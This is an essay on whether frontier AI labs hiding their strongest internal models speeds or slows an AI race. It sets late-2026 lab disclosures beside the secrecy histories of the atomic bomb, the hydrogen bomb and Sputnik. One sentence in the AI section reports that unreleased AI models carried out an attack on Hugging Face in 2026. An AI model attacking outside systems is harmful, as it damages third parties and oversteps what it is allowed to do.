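# Does hiding the most capable AI models slow or speed up the race to build them?

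## What can be hidden at the AI frontier, and how rivals may respond

Companies that develop artificial intelligence must decide whether to sell each new model, describe it or keep quiet about it. By November 2026 this decision had become hard for two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had internal models far more powerful than anything they had released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a news report based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some people at the companies were asking whether to keep future models internal permanently, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Neither company had adopted either course as a general policy, as Exame noted in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), and OpenAI had released two new models,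 GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only a week before.

Much of that debate concerns what such a model might do if strangers could use it. How competitors respond when they learn of it, or don't, is a separate question. A laboratory with a model well ahead of the public ones can release it, announce it but hold it back, or say nothing. If it says nothing, other laboratories and states may continue at their own pace because they don't know what is possible, or they may assume a rival is far ahead and speed up. The concern is a race, in which developers or states spend more, move faster or take more risk because a rival might get there first.

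### The gap between internal and public models

Here, "the frontier" means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, whether or not the public knows of them. Journalists and companies often use the term for the best models on sale, which in late 2026 were not the best models in existence. A withheld model is a finished or nearly finished model that its developer does not offer to the public. The developer may keep the model secret or announce it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Some withheld models still have outside users. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as models that companies gave only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026.

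Writers also use the term "internal deployment", which means something slightly different. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model.

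The internal-public gap is the distance, in time or in capability, between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. If progress speeds up, the gap in capability can grow even when the gap in time stays the same. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, a six-month delay holds back about as much progress as an eleven-month delay used to.

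A gap can open between a developer's best internal model and its public ones for several reasons. Testing takes time and may reveal problems. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to have longer to meet its own safety criteria. A model that many people can reach is also easier to misuse and copy. The largest models may cost too much to run for millions of customers, so developers often train smaller, cheaper derivatives and sell those. Strong models are useful inside the company too. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, though the figure comes from interviews and informal polls and is somewhat doubtful. Stix and colleagues argue that a company able to automate its own researchers may come to find selling access a poor business by comparison. A gap can help to sustain itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps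 in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies use their best systems to build the next ones, so internal use shapes what the public later gets.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That figure compares only released models, so it gives some idea of how close the followers are, but not of how far ahead the leaders' unreleased models are.

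### Existence, strength and method

A developer can hide that a capability exists, how strong it is, or how its researchers produced it. It can also reveal some of these while hiding others.

Anthropic's internal models are an example of models whose existence was hidden. Anyone could guess that the company had unreleased systems, but METR's report identified Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026 respectively. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022. This may be the model an Anthropic employee had described to a journalist by 2023 as "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", half a year before ChatGPT came out. The general method was known throughout this time, since every large developer trains a model to predict a vast body of text and then refines it. A competitor could know this method without knowing that Anthropic had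 just used it to finish another model.

A model's capabilities can stay hidden even when its existence is widely known. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had markedly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where it put its central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The numbers differ very little, and they concern the pace of research rather than the power of any one model. Still, a competitor who read only the public version would have formed a lower estimate than Anthropic's own staff held.

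On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores on a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Lower scores are better. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and at around 0.76 OpenAI's models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets. A rival can use them to judge roughly how good OpenAI's models are, but not to work out how to build one. Pachocki conceded that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

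Anthropic drew a similar line when it opened its records to METR. It let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing what was driving Anthropic's speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also mentioned commercial sensitivity and accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check.

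In limited disclosure, a developer tells a government, an evaluator or a rival state about a capability without telling the public. The public may still learn the outsider's judgement without seeing the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, and also thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Charnock and colleagues propose making limited disclosure routine. Sensitive details would go to regulators, or to auditors under confidentiality agreements, and some would become public after a short delay.

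None of this works perfectly, because people use withheld models and the results get out. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that he had produced with an unreleased version of Claude. In the summer of 2026, unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Competitors could draw conclusions from either event without an announcement from the developer.

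### How a rival's conduct may change

Learning that something can be done, even without learning how, can spur rivals to pursue it. Economists call this response to a feasibility signal the encouragement effect. After Hiroshima, for example, no government had to wonder whether an atomic bomb would explode. The signal tends to intensify a race because it removes the fear of spending money on a dead end, and the obvious way to suppress the signal is to keep the capability secret.

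A leak of the method itself helps a follower even more, because it removes doubt about whether the approach works and also spares the follower the failed experiments. Methods can leak through published papers, departing staff or theft. Releasing a model can also help followers, since competitors can be customers, and Stix and colleagues think a leading company might hold back its best systems for that reason. Leaks mostly intensify the race because they bring followers closer to the leader, though how much depends on how soon the followers would have found the method themselves.

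Openness can also slow a race through the discouragement effect (economists call this the competition effect), in which a laggard reduces its effort after learning that a rival is far ahead. A leader that hides its lead forgoes this effect. But the same news could instead make rivals work harder. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed a large shift of its computing power towards internal research, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own. The response probably depends largely on the size of the gap, since a developer four months behind has less reason to give up than one that is four years behind.

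The alarm effect is the restraint, regulation or talks that follow when a capability or an accident becomes visible. It slows the race, but it can't happen if secrecy keeps people from seeing anything alarming. OpenAI was hoping for this kind of response when it published its scores. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to development and cross it only after meeting a stated safety milestone.

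Miscalculation, meaning any costly decision taken because someone over- or underestimated a rival's strength, could either slow or speed up the race. A laboratory that underestimates its rivals may feel less pressure to compete, which slows the race for as long as the error lasts. Overestimation speeds it up. A laboratory that cannot see its rivals' internal models may decide it is safest to assume they are level with it, and cut its testing short.

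Outsiders misjudged the pace of AI progress in 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors) that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once internal models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, but METR found a speed-up of roughly two times. These were observers' errors, though, and showing miscalculation in the full sense would require evidence that a rival acted on such an error.

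A strategic shock is a sudden, large correction of beliefs about a rival's strength, followed by hurried decisions. Many American investors and officials experienced something like this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Shocks mostly intensify the race, because frightened people can quickly arrange funding and countermeasures, although a bad enough fright may also start talks. Secrecy can delay a shock but may make the correction larger when it comes.

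### What would count as slowing a race

An action dampens a race if it has some of these observable effects: developers or states commit less money, release dates move back, developers keep safety work they would otherwise have cut, fewer newcomers enter, and hostile acts such as theft, sabotage or military threats become rarer. It inflames the race if it has the opposite effects.

These measures can move in different directions. Stix and colleagues describe a future in which companies selectively "cool" the race by no longer releasing their best systems or sharing information about them. In that future, release dates move back, but the companies put all their effort into reaching the goal first in private. Safety work could suffer too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and they face no such pressure over a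 model they never release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model, the first long stage of teaching it from data, to allow for more security. That delay alone would have suggested that the race was cooling, but METR was finding at the same time that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Judging whether secrecy slowed or sped up a race, whether for bombs or for AI models, requires knowing what the rivals knew, what they did next, and what they would have done anyway. Rivals often know more than the public, since laboratories hire each other's staff and states employ spies. Evidence of what they did next has to go beyond what they said they would do. What they would have done anyway is the hardest to establish, because big programmes have plans and budgets that predate the news. It usually takes documents, or a comparison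 with someone the news did not reach.

OpenAI's scores give a small trial of the method. When OpenAI published them on 22 November, competitors could already test GPT-6.2, which had gone on sale five days earlier. The scores also let them see a further step from GPT-6.2 to the next internal model, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, picks out from the graph. Eight days after the scores came out, he was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their own. McCandlish had promised on 5 November, more than two weeks before OpenAI published anything, that Anthropic would share its own analysis of its rate of progress in the coming weeks. If Anthropic had then included scores in that analysis, they would have been weak evidence that OpenAI's openness had prompted it to publish them.

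## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

Historians can reconstruct in unusual detail what rivals knew about the atomic bomb and how they responded, because Russia has released many of the Soviet project's papers since the 1990s. David Holloway, who wrote the first full history of that project, reviews the evidence in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The case begins before any government had a bomb project, when a few physicists tried to keep a measurement out of the journals.

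### Physicists stop publishing

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that a neutron could split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split, or fission, released two or more new neutrons, those could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction could drive a power station or possibly a bomb. Physicists in New York and Paris set out to count the neutrons.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep findings on fission from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). But by mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had found that each fission released about two neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Meanwhile, Szilard's friends proposed an arrangement to laboratories abroad. Physicists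 would send papers to a journal to establish who had been first, the journal would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate privately in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to support the plan.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team expected to lose credit and funding if somebody else broke the pact. They also doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers out of Germany and the Soviet Union. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). George Thomson then warned the British government, and three German physicists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Weart concludes that the French paper prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the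 Soviet Union too.

The encouragement effect here came from a number published in a journal, six years before any explosion. The effect of a successful pact is harder to judge. Few laboratories could do the experiment, so silence would probably have gained some time. But German physicists already knew about fission, and the idea of a uranium bomb was common knowledge in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery.

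American physicists began censoring themselves in 1940, without any order from the government. That June, two researchers at Berkeley published a step toward making plutonium, an artificial element that can also fuel a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, his committee was deciding what American physicists could publish on the subject.

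Columbia had already withheld one result that spring, which probably slowed Germany. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon would work. German physicists made their own measurements later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. If they had seen the American measurement, they might have caught their mistake. The British neglected carbon too, so the censorship also misled a country that would soon be an ally.

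Breit's committee could hide results, but readers could still notice that the papers had stopped. In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron to set it off. No American responded to the discovery. In 1942 Flerov, by then in the army, found that American journals no longer carried new work on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

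It's less clear whether Flerov's letter changed anything. In a remark quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, Igor Golovin, an assistant to the man who later ran the Soviet project, said he believed that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. But Stalin's spies were already supplying firmer information. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995) leaves open whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the British and American plans, in early 1942. Flerov's reasoning shows that someone who knows the field can take silence as a sign that a weapon is feasible, but that inference probably wasn't what moved Stalin.

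### The race against Germany

Szilard and his friends wanted secrecy because they feared a German bomb, and the same fear drove the early American project. They knew that Germans had discovered fission and that Germany had excellent physicists, but after September 1939 nobody outside Germany could see what those physicists were doing.

Fear alone led to little progress on a bomb. Szilard and Albert Einstein prompted Washington to set up a uranium committee in 1939, but it remained nearly inactive. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, calculated that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, rather than the tons others had assumed. Britain's MAUD committee checked the idea and reported in July 1941 that about twenty-five pounds would be enough and that a bomb might take two to three years.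 Churchill decided to go ahead. American scientists saw the findings that summer, and in October Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, briefed Roosevelt and got permission to explore further. The findings were also alarming, because they implied that Germany, too, could have a bomb before the war ended.

The Germans were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Holloway cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on their project in all, while well over 100,000 worked on the Manhattan Project, the American effort, at its height. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, how much money he needed. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. The Germans never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. When the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima, Heisenberg was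 a prisoner in an English country house that his captors had bugged. He supposed at first that some dilettante had fooled the Americans, and he was still unclear about how much uranium a bomb needed. Historians disagree about whether he got the physics wrong or was never eager to build a bomb.

Neither side could see the other's progress, and they reacted in opposite ways. The Americans assumed the worst and hurried. Heisenberg and his colleagues heard nothing to suggest that a bomb was within reach, so they felt little pressure to go faster. American secrecy was part of the reason, though Germany's choice in 1942 also reflected its limited wartime resources. However, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, Heisenberg later attributed the Nazi government's growing interest in nuclear physics to worry about an American bomb.

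American intelligence had overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb but eventually concluded, correctly, that Germany was far behind, as War on the Rocks notes in a review of Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies*. Much of the proof came in November 1944, when the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the Allied armies looking for nuclear research, found German papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on competition with Germany, and it did not slow down. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. At the time of the test, the government had already spent most of the project's money and was still at war with Japan.

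### The Soviet programme before and after Hiroshima

John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, had passed the MAUD findings to Moscow by October 1941, the same month that Bush briefed Roosevelt. The Soviets did not act on them. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Beria suspected that the British had planted the information.

The findings contradicted the view of most Soviet experts, who had assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*. But shortly before the German invasion, two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had used a paper published by Peierls to help them calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. The invasion stopped their work before they published the result.

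In September 1942 the Soviet State Defense Committee, the small wartime cabinet that Stalin chaired, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research. Its Decree No. 2352 (1942) required the Academy to set up a laboratory, separate a little uranium-235 for experiments, and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Even this preliminary work went slowly because the laboratories were short of equipment. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist Stalin put in charge, read the MAUD report late in 1942 and judged the bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

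Kurchatov knew a good deal about the American project but could not get his own government to match it. In a letter to Beria on 29 September 1944, he described the "colossal" work abroad and called the Soviet situation "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took over the project at the end of that year, and it began to move faster. In May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff.

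During these nearly four years, Soviet leaders had most of the information a feasibility signal is supposed to convey, because spies had given it to them. They responded with a small research project because they were fighting for survival and did not fully trust the source.

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin's interpreter recalled only a nod, but three Soviet officials who were there remembered Stalin saying in private that the Soviet project would have to speed up. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Two weeks later, on 20 August, Stalin signed a State Defense Committee edict that reorganized the Soviet project.

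| | Before Hiroshima | After the edict of 20 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945 | More than 600,000 by 1951, most of them mining or prospecting for uranium or doing construction work |
| Authority | A laboratory under Kurchatov, in Beria's charge from late 1944 | A Special Committee of nine under Beria, with a new directorate to run research, factories and mines |
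| Money | Low priority beside the war effort | Its own account at the State Bank and its own category in the state budget |
| Uranium | Some known deposits in Central Asia, barely developed | Prospecting across the Soviet Union, and mines in Eastern Europe |

The staff figures are Holloway's. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) puts the wartime core even lower, at about twenty physicists and a small staff. The edict also barred every outside organisation from interfering in the new directorate's work, or even asking about it, without the State Defense Committee's permission. Under one article, Beria was to organise foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, so continued espionage was part of the new programme's plan from the start. Kurchatov's handwritten notes (1946) record that Stalin told him in January 1946 to work "on a Russian scale"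 and not to look for the cheapest way.

The end of the war in Europe explains part of this growth. Once the Soviet Union no longer had to fight Germany, it could spare people and steel. Victory also gave it German specialists, the mines of eastern Germany and a hidden store of a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first reactor. But peace alone doesn't explain the timing well. Germany surrendered in May, and that month Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 people. A decree of 15 May also raised the plans for uranium mining and processing, which shows that the project would have kept growing anyway, but neither the request nor the decree resembled the August programme.

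That leaves Hiroshima as the most likely trigger. It's less clear what Stalin learned from it, since he already knew so much. The bombing removed any doubt about whether his intelligence on the bomb had been planted. It also showed that the bomb was stronger than expected. Before the first test, a Soviet intelligence report had predicted a yield of 5 kilotons of TNT, and the actual yield was several times that. Finally, it showed that the United States now had the weapon and would use it. Sergey Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, thinks the bombing shocked Stalin less than people suppose. In November 1945 Stalin was telling a Polish communist that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. Radchenko thinks he wanted the bomb mainly as a mark of a great power. Holloway stresses Stalin's fear that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement.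 On either reading, Stalin was responding more to his rival having a bomb than to the news that one was feasible.

Stolen information helped the Soviets design the bomb more than it influenced their decision to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. It included a problem with plutonium that they could not have discovered themselves because they had none to test. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) set out two designs, one modelled on the bomb tested in New Mexico and the other on the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They still had to check everything, since they could not be sure that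 Fuchs was reliable. The museum's history estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years.

Some of the help was public. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the American government released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the general physics and described the different ways the Americans had produced uranium-235 and plutonium, but it left out how the bomb was put together. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, supported its release partly to set limits on what his scientists could discuss. The report was useful to a rival mainly because it showed which expensive routes had worked. The New York Review of Books says it helped Soviet scientists choose among the possibilities, but its contribution is hard to separate from that of the spies, who had been reporting on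 the same routes for years.

Getting the materials for a bomb held the Soviets back longer than learning how to make one. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947. Problems with plutonium production shut down the first production reactor for a year, and in August 1945 the government did not know where its uranium would come from. Groves had quietly bought up about 97 percent of the known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. According to Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, this significantly hampered the Soviet project. Groves's control of uranium may have delayed the Soviet bomb more than secrecy about how to make one.

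### Proposals to tell the Soviet Union first

Some of the scientists had expected a race and suggested ways to avoid it. The physicist Niels Bohr had joined the Allied project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In a memorandum to Roosevelt in July 1944, he argued that no country could keep the bomb to itself for long, and that a dangerous competition would follow unless the great powers agreed on controls beforehand. He wanted the British and Americans to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed while the three were still allies and before the weapon was ready. They would not need to share technical details. Bohr hoped that this limited disclosure between governments would build trust.

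Churchill had already met Bohr in May and dismissed the idea. Roosevelt received him warmly in August, but in September he and Churchill signed a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, rejecting any announcement to the world. They also called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, wrote the Franck Report in June 1945. One of them was Szilard, who had organised the attempt at secrecy in 1939. They warned that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement on control. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

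The report also contains an early argument for hiding a capability. Franck's group wrote that if there was little chance of an international agreement, it might be better not to reveal the bomb at all. Other countries would then have to guess whether it worked and would enter the race reluctantly. The group accepted that this meant not using the bomb against Japan.

A panel of four scientists, Fermi, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, replied within days that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China before the bomb was used that the work had made progress. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, eventually agreed that Stalin should be told, although James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, had opposed it. Byrnes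 thought the bomb would be useful for putting pressure on Moscow. Truman's brief remark at Potsdam fell well short of the committee's advice because he neither mentioned atomic energy nor proposed talks.

Soviet intelligence files, now open, show that Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb project. The secrecy proposed in the Franck Report would therefore have worked less well on him than intended. It might still have delayed his crash programme, since he had done so little in response to his spies' reports alone. Stalin would have learned almost nothing new under Bohr's plan, but the plan had value because he would have heard about the bomb from his allies.

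Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his research but came to disagree. He believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him, and finds it hard to imagine either Stalin or Truman treating the weapon as a common danger. He still thinks a frank statement at Potsdam would have been better, because it might have made the bomb less damaging to later relations, though he admits Stalin could have heard it as a threat. After Hiroshima, the American and Soviet governments held no substantive talks about the bomb until United Nations negotiations opened in June 1946. By then Stalin suspected the US plan for international control was a way to make the American monopoly permanent.

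### The hidden test of 1949

American officials tried in these years to estimate how long their monopoly would last. They had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and according to Gordin their estimates varied widely. In the autumn of 1945 Groves estimated seven to ten years, then five to twenty, then fifteen to twenty. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, which meant 1951. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb for a long time, and later called this a bad guess. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the probable date at mid-1953.

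Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate estimates of the time the Soviet Union needed to build a bomb. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and the enormous factories that a bomb required, so he thought the Soviet economy could not manage it soon. He was right about the obstacles but underestimated how far Stalin would go to overcome them, using forced labour and industrial plant seized from Eastern Europe. Secrecy within the American government made the estimates worse, because agencies could not pool what they knew. The standard estimate of five years hardly changed as time passed, so the predicted date kept getting later.

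The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. The test came two years later than Kurchatov had originally scheduled, but almost four years earlier than the CIA's best estimate.

Soviet leaders had hinted more freely before they had a bomb. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said publicly that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be one. Gordin attributes both the boast and the later silence to fear of an American attack. Claiming to have a bomb might deter an attack, while revealing a first test might provoke one before the Soviets could build up a stock.

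The Soviet Union kept its first atomic test secret for less than four weeks. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust, and on 23 September Truman announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union. The Soviets were astonished that the Americans had found out.

The discovery quickly reopened an argument in Washington about the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon in which a fission bomb sets off a second reaction in heavy forms of hydrogen. The physicist Edward Teller had worked on the idea during the war, and Los Alamos had held a conference on it in April 1946, but the government had given it little priority. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Oppenheimer who advised on atomic policy, opposed a crash effort to build the bomb, largely on moral grounds. On 31 January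 1950 Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

This is close to a textbook strategic shock. The discovery of the Soviet test led within five months to a major weapons decision, against the advice of the government's own expert committee. Truman might eventually have approved the hydrogen bomb without the test, since Teller would have kept asking for it. But the idea had been around for years, and the test was what prompted a decision.

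The secrecy that mattered here was the four years in which the Soviets hid their progress. An open announcement on 29 August would have surprised Washington almost as much as the dust did. While the Americans believed that they had until 1953, they felt less need to hurry with the hydrogen bomb, so Soviet secrecy probably slowed that part of the race for a time. The Americans then made up for it quickly. (A decade later they would make the opposite mistake, with the missile gap.)

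The evidence that Truman's announcement prompted Moscow to act is unusually good. Soviet physicists had met in the summer of 1949, concluded that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, and recommended going ahead. Beria, who was busy with the fission bomb, did nothing for months, and the only important thing that changed in that time was the American announcement. After Truman's statement appeared in the newspapers, Beria asked Kurchatov and others to draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. Beria wrote in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy was going to have one.

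Nobody had yet shown that a hydrogen bomb would work, so the Soviet leaders were reacting to an announced American plan. If the United States had kept that plan quiet, Beria might have focused on other work for longer. Soviet intelligence would have been a poor substitute for the announcement, because the American ideas about the weapon that Fuchs had passed on turned out to be misleading.

The Soviets responded less to an American thermonuclear test they knew little about than to a later one they could identify. In November 1952 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device with a yield of about ten megatons. The Soviets did not learn its yield and were unsure what kind of device it was, and Holloway says they paid it only limited attention. By the spring of 1954 they had aircraft collecting radioactive debris, and they recognised the next big American test as thermonuclear. Holloway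 thinks this seems to have prompted Soviet designers to find their own version of the two-stage American design, which they tested in November 1955. He finds no sign that the debris showed them how to do it. The comparison is rough, because Soviet scientists had also learned a great deal between the two American tests, including from a test of their own in 1953.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

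The United States showed that the bomb worked by destroying Hiroshima, so historians can't fully separate the effect of learning that such a weapon was possible from the effect of watching a rival use it. An AI company doesn't attack anyone when it announces a strong model, so the announcement should frighten other governments less than Hiroshima did. The hydrogen bomb decisions of 1950 may therefore be a better guide than the Soviet crash programme of 1945, although they too came from two states that each feared the other would start a war.

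Espionage makes it hard to apply the Soviet timetable to other cases. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test its first bomb, but it was very determined and already had a description of its rival's design. A competitor that knows only that an AI model exists, and has none of its code or training methods, might need longer. It might also need much less time, because the leading AI laboratories already share most of their general approach. They do not have to find a new mineral and build an industry around it, although they do need large numbers of advanced chips.

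The AI race also has more rivals. After 1945 only the Soviet Union had both the motive and the resources to catch up soon, so the race depended on its response. In 2026 several companies and at least two states are competing, and open-weight models are close behind. If one competitor gives up after seeing how far ahead the leader is, another may carry on.

An AI capability also usually isn't proved at a single moment, as the bomb was when it exploded, because models improve gradually and people disagree about what their results mean. Gordin draws a similar lesson for forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. American officials in the 1940s were watching one country for one device that the United States had already built, whereas AI forecasters have many private companies to watch and no agreed description of what they are trying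 to predict.

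## Hidden weapons in the Cold War, 1955 to 1993

After 1949 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs and began to compete over how to deliver them. Each wanted an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other and that no defence could stop in flight. A rocket of that size can also put a satellite into orbit, so progress in space was a sign of progress in missiles.

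In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use three episodes from the period to illustrate a formal model. They argue that the public launch of the Sputnik satellite started a race, that uncertainty about Soviet missiles led the United States into a rapid build-up, and that South Africa avoided a race by hiding its bombs. Documents that governments have since released support some of this account but contradict several of its facts.

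### Sputnik, October 1957

The space race began about two years before the first satellite, partly because Americans misread a Soviet article about satellites. The article reached American newspapers and the CIA, and readers took it as evidence that the Soviet Union was racing to launch a satellite. Siddiqi (2017) writes in *Sputnik remembered* that no such plan existed. He counts the resulting anxiety as one reason, though not the main one, why the Eisenhower administration announced on 29 July 1955 that it would launch a satellite. It planned the launch for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958.

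Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet rocket designer, wrote to his government almost immediately after hearing of the announcement. On 30 January 1956 the Council of Ministers approved a heavy scientific satellite for launch in 1957, according to a document from Nebraska Studies. Siddiqi therefore dates the start of the race to about 1955, Fordham News reports. Korolev had learned only that the Americans had committed themselves, not that a satellite would work, since nobody had yet put anything into orbit. The American commitment presumably strengthened his case in Moscow. The Soviet leadership had reacted in much the same way to Truman's 1950 announcement about the hydrogen bomb.

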